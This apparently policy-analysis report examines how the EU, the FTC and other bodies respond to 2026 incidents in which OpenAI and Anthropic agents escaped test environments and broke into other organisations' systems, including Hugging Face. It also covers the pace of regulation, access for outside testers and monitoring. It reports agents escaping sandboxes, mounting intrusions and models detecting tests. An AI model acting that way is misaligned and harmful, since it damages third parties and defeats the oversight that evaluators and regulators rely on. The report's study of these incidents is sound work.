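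OpenAI and Anthropic were quicker to tell the Commission about that summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 31 July Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them before disclosing the incidents publicly. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

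The Commission used them within the month, sending requests for information to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies had already been contacted. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* places that post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

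Sources also disagree about what the Commission asked these companies. The Mondaq briefing says that more than 30 received questions about copyright and counts the questions about safety separately, as does Nemko, a testing and certification company. In October, however, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's announced total, and Boursorama's report also applies that total to both subjects together. Her version is therefore more likely, and it means that most of the companies in the Commission's first round of enforcement received no questions about safety.

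The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use a model. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that assessing them required great expertise and enough time.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies contacted in August. The Commission did not name the companies, and on 1 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that it was in close contact with both developers. That contact may have been an alternative to a formal demand, because the European Commission's *Article 91* explains that the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it sends a request.

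On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The same day, dpa's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported Virkkunen's confirmation that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that article in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and made formal demands.

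According to the French site KultureGeek, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. It asked how often their agents had broken into other people's systems, which of these incidents had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission had to ask the first question because it depended on the developers to detect the incidents, even though it has more legal power over frontier models than any other regulator described so far.

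On 4 December, 144 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. It cited people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said that the institution had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although several outlets had been calling the case an investigation since October.

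### What formal proceedings would add

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, the Commission can use its investigative powers without opening proceedings. It must open them if it wants to impose a fine, and it then has to follow these steps:

1. The Commission notifies the developer of its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the developer did wrong.
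2. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.
3. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the developer supplied misleading information.

Such procedures usually take months or even years, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. A fine over the summer's incidents is therefore unlikely until well into 2027.

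The Commission can still fine a developer when a case moves slowly. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years. For the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a request sent in October 2026 would move the deadline from July 2031 to October 2031. Further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest, not counting any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice.

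The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and are the nearest European equivalent to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission wouldn't have to predict 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, but it would need initial evidence that the developer had broken the AI Act, so it could not stop a dangerous model whose developer had obeyed every rule. ZDFheute reports that Brussels is not currently discussing bans on models or on some of their capabilities.

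If the Commission decides to test a model, it can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried. This level of access would address METR's warning that ordinary tests can't distinguish a safer model from one that has learned to avoid detection. The spokesperson's statement implies that the Commission had not yet used this power on OpenAI or Anthropic.

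### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

Any European case over these incidents has a legal weakness, because the agents broke into other systems during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extended. According to Punto Informatico, some think the act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the AI Office has no authority over a test, even one that damages somebody else's systems.

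A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the act would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

This reading makes practical sense because the exemption lets researchers experiment without first having to show that an unfinished model is safe, and that purpose no longer applies once the experiment reaches other people's computers. The act's wording also supports it somewhat, since the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". But the act uses that phrase for trials that a developer sets up on purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. An escaped agent is also hard to describe as a product on the market when nobody has supplied it to a customer.

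Under the official's reading, the act would apply only after an escape, so it could not require a developer to build a secure test environment beforehand. A developer that expected a fine for an escape would still have a reason to prevent one, but the Commission could do nothing about a careless developer until an escape happened.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg of another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, since Article 55 also covers risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission would then have to prove that a company with a model on the EU market had failed to consider a danger that arose while it was developing that model, rather than that the act governed the test itself.

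This looks like the stronger argument because it relies on a duty the act states explicitly. But it would not cover a model that a company builds only for itself, and a developer could reply that it had assessed the risk properly and been unlucky. The Commission would need records from before the incident to rebut that, which helps explain why it asked how the companies' assessments had changed.

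The result may also depend on whether the model has been released. The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, but developers continue to test models after release. A company would find it harder to invoke the exemption if its agent ran on a model customers were already using than if it ran on an unreleased one, even if the agent did the same thing.

The companies could also point out that the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents Anthropic disclosed took place before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, so the Commission could answer that the conduct was already unlawful and only the means of punishing it were new.

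Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reducing risks, reporting safety incidents and correcting faults. It would be embarrassing for them to argue that they had no such responsibilities during tests. But a voluntary code cannot bring conduct under the act if the act exempts it. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first court battles with the companies.

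### The Federal Trade Commission, legislators and a private suit

The US Federal Trade Commission had formally gone further than Brussels by opening an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers that their technology may pose to consumers. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 but declined to say more (Associated Press, 2026). The New York Post, which broke the story, said the investigation had been under way for months.

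It is hard to predict what the FTC could find. Breaking into a stranger's server doesn't deceive customers, so the FTC would have a stronger deception case if a developer had made claims about its safeguards that the incidents proved false. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid. But the known victims were mostly organisations, and the FTC would have to show how the intrusions had harmed consumers.

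Legislators have also taken up the incidents, in an Australian parliamentary hearing and a US Senate inquiry. Both count as questions on the scale above. Legislators can make executives answer in public and use what they learn to write a new law, but they can't fine a company for breaking an existing one.

A private suit over the Hugging Face intrusion could produce a kind of sanction without a regulator's involvement, because a court can order a company to pay damages. A suit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. Its claims remain accusations until a court rules on them.

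| Case | Who can act | Furthest stage publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 | California's attorney general | Accusation, as of February 2026 |
| Safety at about ten developers | European Commission | Question |
| Agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | European Commission | Question, with formal proceedings planned |
| Dangers to consumers from several companies' AI | US Federal Trade Commission | Investigation |
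| Agent incidents | Australian parliament, US Senate | Question |
| Hugging Face intrusion | A court, in a private suit | Accusation |

The table probably understates how much officials are doing. The FTC's investigation went on for some time before the public heard of it, and California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating.

### What the lack of sanctions proves

None of these cases appears to have produced a finding by early December 2026, and no authority is known to have sanctioned a frontier developer for developing or releasing a model unsafely. The Commission fined Google $1 billion in July, according to The Next Web, but under the Digital Markets Act, which concerns competition. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish a large American developer under a law it knows how to enforce.

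Four months without a fine under the AI Act are weak evidence of whether the act works. Suppose an observer is 50 per cent confident that the act is effective, and assumes that a useless act would never lead to a fine. If an effective act had a 5 per cent chance of producing a fine within four months, four months without one would lower that confidence to 49 per cent. If it had an 80 per cent chance of producing one within three years, three years without one would lower the observer's confidence from 50 to 17 per cent. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar contrast.

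The calculation assumes that there are offences to punish. If companies obey a law because they fear punishment, regulators will impose few fines, so a count of sanctions can't distinguish a law that everyone obeys from one that nobody enforces. How companies behave is better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before they told the public, whereas OpenAI took four weeks to inform Australia about the Medicare breach. The Commission's new powers were soon to take effect, which may explain some of the difference. But both companies were about to publish their accounts anyway, and they had an obvious interest in the Commission hearing the news from them first.

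The newness of the law is a weaker excuse in California, where SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December. OpenAI's framework and its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex were both public in February. The evidence about the model's autonomy was inside the company, but the attorney general could have said how he interpreted the clause without that evidence.

Some obstacles to enforcement in Europe may persist after the rules are no longer new. The AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told ZDFheute that the responsible unit in the AI Office needs many more people and more technical expertise. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. After the fine against Google, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, and a case against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke him again.

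The Commission's next decision will be more informative than the number of fines so far. It has had the companies' replies since 24 November and has the power to act on them. If it has neither opened proceedings nor explained why it won't by the end of January 2027, inexperience will no longer be enough to explain its inaction.

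## Whether outside checks can keep pace with releases

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before answering the European Commission's questions in November 2026. Legal scholars call this kind of lag the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it.

### Why control tends to come late

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that new technologies were developing ever faster while the law was, if anything, slowing down. He attributed the slowdown to deadlocked legislatures, agencies that left old rules in place and courts that took years. As a result, some technologies came under obsolete rules and others under none.

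*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, gives an example from air pollution. The US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. Enforcing the requirements unchanged after an update would have been absurd.

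The historian of science David Collingridge described a different difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can control a technology in its early stages, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

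The dilemma and the pacing problem call for different remedies, although Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. If a parliament could pass a law overnight, it would have solved the pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know which law to pass.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct. For AI, this favours models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw them. It also favours releasing a model to a few customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

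The historical record is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and only later cleaned them up. The article counts this as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. It also lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among those that societies have found hardest to manage, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI models.

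### How long releases, articles and laws take

OpenAI's main releases in the first nine months of 2026 came on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July and 3 September. The gaps were 28, 49, 77 and 56 days, an average of about seven and a half weeks.

The industry moves at a similar speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The gains from one leader to the next have also become smaller, so a new leader doesn't necessarily bring a new kind of danger.

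The table converts some other processes into OpenAI's average interval between releases.

| Process | Time | OpenAI release intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from the start of the test to the end of the attack | 5 days | 0.1 |
| From GPT-4o's launch to the Washington Post's report on its rushed tests | 60 days | 1.1 |
| From Gemini's intrusions to the Wall Street Journal's report | About 4 months | 2.3 |
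| From OpenAI's admission over Hugging Face to its replies to the Commission | 126 days | 2.4 |
| From the introduction of California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, to SB 53 taking effect | 23 months | 13 |
| From the proposal of the EU AI Act to the first power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months | 37 |

Reporters work much faster than legislators, and they sometimes publish before a model is released. The Financial Times published its story on shortened testing five days before OpenAI released o3. But the press is only this quick when an insider comes forward early, which is unpredictable.

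The figures for legislation make it look worse at keeping pace than it is, because a legislature doesn't have to pass a new law for each model. Once SB 53 was in force, it applied to every later release that met its threshold.

### 126 days in Brussels

OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The replies that KultureGeek dates to 24 November came 126 days later.

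Most of that time passed before the Commission had asked all its questions. Its enforcement powers began on day 12, but it made formal demands about the incidents only in the autumn. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent further specific questions on 6 November, day 108. The answers arrived 18 days later.

A regulator could shorten much of this delay without a change in the law. Some of it arose because the powers were new, and some because the Commission chose to ask broad questions first. Virkkunen told ECO that the first steps are always requests for information. A regulator that had its questions ready before an incident could send them within days.

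At least two new models appeared during the 126 days. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI would have released another in October if it had not shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Epoch AI lists eight models from the two companies in an earlier period of almost the same length, from 5 February to 9 June, not counting small and "Pro" versions.

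### The case that outside checks come too late

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. Developers release models faster than outsiders can investigate them.
2. Once a newer model has replaced an old one, findings about the old one no longer matter.
3. A penalty that arrives after the harm protects nobody.
4. Outsiders cannot make developers wait.

If all four claims hold, journalists and regulators can do little more than document AI accidents after they happen. The timescales above largely support the claim about speed, but the other three claims are weaker.

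### A late penalty can still deter

A fine can deter even if it arrives years later. Under the earlier condition, p × F > g, the chance of paying times the fine had to exceed the gain from the breach. If the company pays after t years and discounts future money at a rate of r a year, the condition becomes

p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t > g.

A 6.4 per cent chance of the AI Act's maximum fine was enough to deter the illustrative developer from skipping a slow test, if it had to pay at once. With a three-year delay and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the chance needed rises to 8.5 per cent. At a discount rate of 30 per cent, which might suit a company fighting for its survival, it is still only 14 per cent. Delay weakens deterrence much less than doubt about whether the company will ever have to pay.

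Most disputes never reach a court. As Andrew Askland writes in the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, people settle them based on what they expect a court would do. That works only if both sides can predict the court's decision, and the pacing problem makes this difficult. In July 2026, nobody was sure whether the AI Act covered an agent that escaped from a test. A developer can't weigh a penalty for conduct that may turn out to be lawful, so it matters more that legislators update the rules quickly than that regulators punish quickly.

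Deterrence also depends on a company knowing that it is taking a risk. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, and no fine could have made it avoid a danger it had failed to imagine, though a large one might have made it look harder for such dangers. For the worst harms, no fine is big enough, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Old findings can keep their value after a new model is released, because an investigation is often about how a company works rather than about a particular model. If a developer skipped a test because its managers set the launch date first, the finding applies to the next launch too.

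*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing a company's legal duties on characteristics of the company itself, regardless of which models it is making. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

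American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies. It regulates medicines product by product, which makes sense because drug development is slow and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by mismanaging itself, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank.

One objection to model-based rules is that any technical threshold becomes outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At about the same time, OpenAI introduced o1, which got better results by spending longer on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

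Legislators set training-compute thresholds to catch the most capable models, but the thresholds can miss a model that matches a recent leader. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 operations in training, just under the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's threshold. Yet the model scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, practically the same as GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. The compute estimate is uncertain, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the AI Act's threshold.

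Counting the operations is hard as well. It is unclear whether a developer should include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. If one model helps to design the next, some of its training might also count towards the new one. Developers could use any of these ambiguities to stay just below the threshold. Companies could also try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting themselves up on paper, but courts have long experience with that tactic, and only a handful of companies could be trying it.

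Under the company-based approach, a developer would report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or running. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase capability or risk sharply. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was a "new" one. The duty would also extend to internal use, weak security and careless vetting of staff, which a rule about releases may not cover.

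SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act go part of the way, since both combine a threshold for computing power with tests of a company's size.

The approach keeps a duty in force as models are replaced, but it doesn't speed up investigations. And if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, a spending threshold will miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this beyond making hospitals, power grids and other vital services harder to attack.

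### Making developers wait

Outsiders can't make developers wait under American law as it stands. A legislature could change that by requiring a review before release, as Just Security and some members of Congress have proposed. Such a regime would need four parts:

1. A regulator sets the standard that a model must meet.
2. The developer submits evidence that its model meets the standard, and an independent body tests the claim.
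3. The regulator can block the release if the evidence falls short.
4. After release, the developer reports incidents, so that the regulator learns what the tests missed.

If a regulator can act only after release, a slow investigation benefits the developer, which keeps selling the model in the meantime. Requiring approval before release gives the developer a reason to run tests early and invest in better ones, because every day without good evidence costs it money.

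Nuclear power and civil aviation offer some encouragement. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both as successes because their operators built precaution into equipment, training and daily routine. Frontier AI shares two of the conditions that helped, a small number of sites and technically competent operators, but it lacks a third, stable designs. Engineers learned how reactors and airliners fail because they ran the same designs for years, whereas AI developers replace theirs within months. A review that slowed releases would give everyone more time to learn from each model.

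The regulator would also need enough staff. The number of models under review at any time equals their arrival rate multiplied by the length of a review. If five developers each submitted a model every seven and a half weeks, about three would be under review at once if a review took 30 days, and 12 if it took as long as the Commission's exchange with OpenAI. With the longer reviews, a regulator that could handle only six models at once would have a growing queue until developers submitted fewer. This would limit AI development without a legislature having voted to do so, though some people would welcome the limit.

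The law would again have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models already on sale, and reviewing every adjustment would be unworkable. If only large changes needed approval, developers would have a reason to make many small ones.

### Independent testers in 2026

A mandatory review would rely on people who can test frontier models, and in 2026 they were struggling to do so thoroughly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some outside testers had only days with a new model, where they used to have weeks. Developers often gave them a single connection, shared with other testers, and they hit its usage limit before they could finish a thorough evaluation.

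Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A law could fix this by giving testers a right to enough time and access.

Good tests are becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, which would have meant testing it on other people's systems.

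Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every leading model scores 95 per cent on a test, it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly less capable one, and the high scores may only show that developers trained their models on it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the group had started tracking 13 more tests, after adding nine in June. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, so their behaviour in a test may not predict their behaviour afterwards.

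Even a reviewer with a legal right of access would have to decide on incomplete evidence. Blocking every model whose safety it couldn't establish might mean blocking nearly all of them, but approving the doubtful ones would reassure the public more than it should.

### What waiting would cost

The illustrative developer expected a new model to add $1 billion to its annual sales. A 30-day review would delay about $82 million of those sales, and a 126-day review would delay about $345 million. The lost profit would be smaller than the delayed sales, and the old model would remain on the market.

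Delaying a release would also hurt users, because programmers and scientists would wait longer for a better model that may help them fix bugs or analyse data. Delay can even reduce safety, because the people who defend computer systems use the same models as the people who attack them. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests a compromise in which defenders get a model before everyone else.

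The effect on competition depends on which developers have to wait. A seven-week delay for every developer would leave their ranking unchanged. If only one had to wait, it would lose as much time as a typical leader spends at the top, which explains why developers fear rules that bind them and not their rivals. Developers in other countries are the most likely to escape a delay, although a government can require a review of any model sold on its territory, just as the EU already applies the AI Act to American and Chinese companies.

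Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make it harder for outside checks to keep pace with releases. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If a country held back its own closed models for four months while open-weight models from abroad came out immediately, the closed models available to the public would have little or no lead. The delay would also slow open-weight developers if they learn from the closed models they try to match, but nobody knows by how much.

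### Harm that no later check can undo

Deterrence and company-based duties both depend on having time to do better after a mistake. That condition fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The four-month gap also gives regulators a rough deadline. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, a downloadable model may have the same ability about four months later, which is almost exactly how long the Commission took to get its answers from OpenAI. The gap is an average for general capability, so a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly. Developers can also remove some dangerous knowledge before they publish weights, though others may be able to restore it.

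Publishing a model's weights under an open licence does not exempt the model from the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. But a check on open-weight developers has to work before release or through the fear of punishment, since nothing done after release can limit the damage.

Outside checks have even more trouble with harm during internal use, because it can happen before any review of a release begins. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation on 9 July, when an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in the software around its test environment. The attack ended on 13 July. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, concluded that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" and that a misaligned model could do damage during training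 or in a company's own tests. He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

According to Arab48, Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act can keep up with the technology because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The duty to assess risks does apply throughout, but the exemption for research and testing leaves it unclear how far the Commission can act on what happens inside a laboratory.

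Occasional inspections would find few such incidents. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. An inspector who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the three.

No agency could have caught the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September as quickly as the company's own alarm did. Only continuous monitoring can catch an event this rare and fast, and only the developer is in a position to run it. A regulator can require such alarms before training starts, set rules for when staff must stop a run, and check the records to see whether staff followed them.

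## What reporters and regulators cannot see, and who can influence them

Reporters and regulators often have too little access, expertise or independence to check a developer. To check its alarm records, for example, an official has to obtain them, understand them and be free to act on what they show. Outsiders learn nothing from records they never receive or can't interpret, and someone who does know about a problem may have a reason to keep quiet if they aren't independent.

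Two figures from autumn 2026 suggest how much outsiders cannot see. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to IT Pro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Only four of the seven agent incidents compared earlier were by OpenAI. Axios reported, according to Fladgate, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators thought acceptable. Bonta's number is an allegation until a court rules, and most of the incidents in the Axios report may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell because the companies hold the logs.

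### Access by invitation

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave the model to another 40 organisations. Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe what they knew about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and that agency had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and published an assessment. The institute found a significant advance in the model's skill at cyberattacks but couldn't say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

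In May, the European Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos after four or five meetings with the company, though OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question. The Commission also had not decided which of its bodies would receive OpenAI's model, so the companies may not have been the only cause of delay.

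In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Months of argument followed over the type and scope of that access, and White House restrictions on foreign use of the model complicated the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts this three months after Anthropic's selected partners received it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before Regnier's confirmation, but ENISA was not getting that version. OpenAI was more forthcoming, since ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

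By then the Commission had the legal power to demand a model, but ENISA obtained Mythos 5 through negotiation. ENISA can warn hospitals and power companies about flaws that a model might exploit, but it can't fine a developer under the AI Act, which the AI Office enforces.

Britain's experience shows how quickly an invitation can be withdrawn. Shortly after Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for models to be withheld from the institute, Kelly reports. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It ended after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

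Butcher also blames the White House for the institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1. That is possible, but OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so a general ban would not easily explain why Anthropic behaved differently.

To make access more dependable, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to work with Canada and Britain on evaluating models. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models. According to Fladgate, the agreement would cover only models already on the market, so neither company would see what the other was using internally.

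Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because spies could steal a model from any organisation that holds a copy. Regnier gave no details when Politico asked how the Commission would protect a model. But models may not be much safer with their developers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that developers lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Officials could reduce the risk by testing on the developer's own computers, which would also make it easier for the developer to watch what they did.

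Even full access would not make all of a developer's choices visible. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define the terms on which the AI Office judges them. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Its documents may report every result without making clear that it could have chosen differently. Martino Lena proposes publishing a standard list of such choices, so that reporters and other outsiders could compare developers without regulators dictating what developers choose.

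### Too few specialists

The AI Office has about 145 employees, according to Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*, but only a fraction supervise the most capable models. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that about 35 did this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gave 37. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gave 38 but described them as additions to the office. Dagens PS says the job will probably require more than 150 people, far more than any of these counts.

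The Commission sent its safety questions to about ten developers. Even if the whole unit worked on nothing else, it would have fewer than four people per developer, including lawyers and managers. With so few staff, it matters what the unit chooses to examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the Commission against spending all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks were in the headlines.

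Part of the difficulty is that the EU's rigid pay scales can't match what developers offer, and Dagens PS reports that hiring is slow. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the director of the whole office ran it. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked on telecommunications policy, including roaming charges. tportal notes that he had no direct experience in AI safety. This would matter less if he had enough specialists beneath him, because heads of regulatory units spend much of their time on law and procedure.

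The American position is worse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November the head of the center's parent institute was also serving as its acting director, and the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its funding as $10 million a year. The unpublished software flaws for the single cybersecurity test that EquiStamp's client wanted would cost between a tenth and a fifth of that.

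Britain's institute has about eight times as much, or roughly $80 million a year. In October the government announced a further £120 million for it. (*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) gives the sums in euros, but its dollar equivalent fits pounds.) The institute also pays less than private companies, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing leading technical staff into government. It has released its testing software, Inspect, which American and other national institutes use. Britain's testers are the best funded of any country's, but they have no legal power to demand a model. The EU unit that does have this power can't hire fast enough.

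Skilled testers are scarce partly because nobody has settled how to do the work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that covers only the final booking would pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to examine every step. Booking a flight may take a few dozen steps, while the attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions, according to the company's own reconstruction, as reported by Hardwareluxx.

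Nobody appears to have published a count of reporters who specialise in AI safety. Reporters need less technical skill than inspectors, because they can show a document to several experts and print their disagreement, as Fortune did with OpenAI's cyber clause. But many people who understand frontier models work or have worked for a developer, or campaign about AI, so a newspaper without its own expertise has to rely on people with a stake in the story.

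### Who pays for AI journalism

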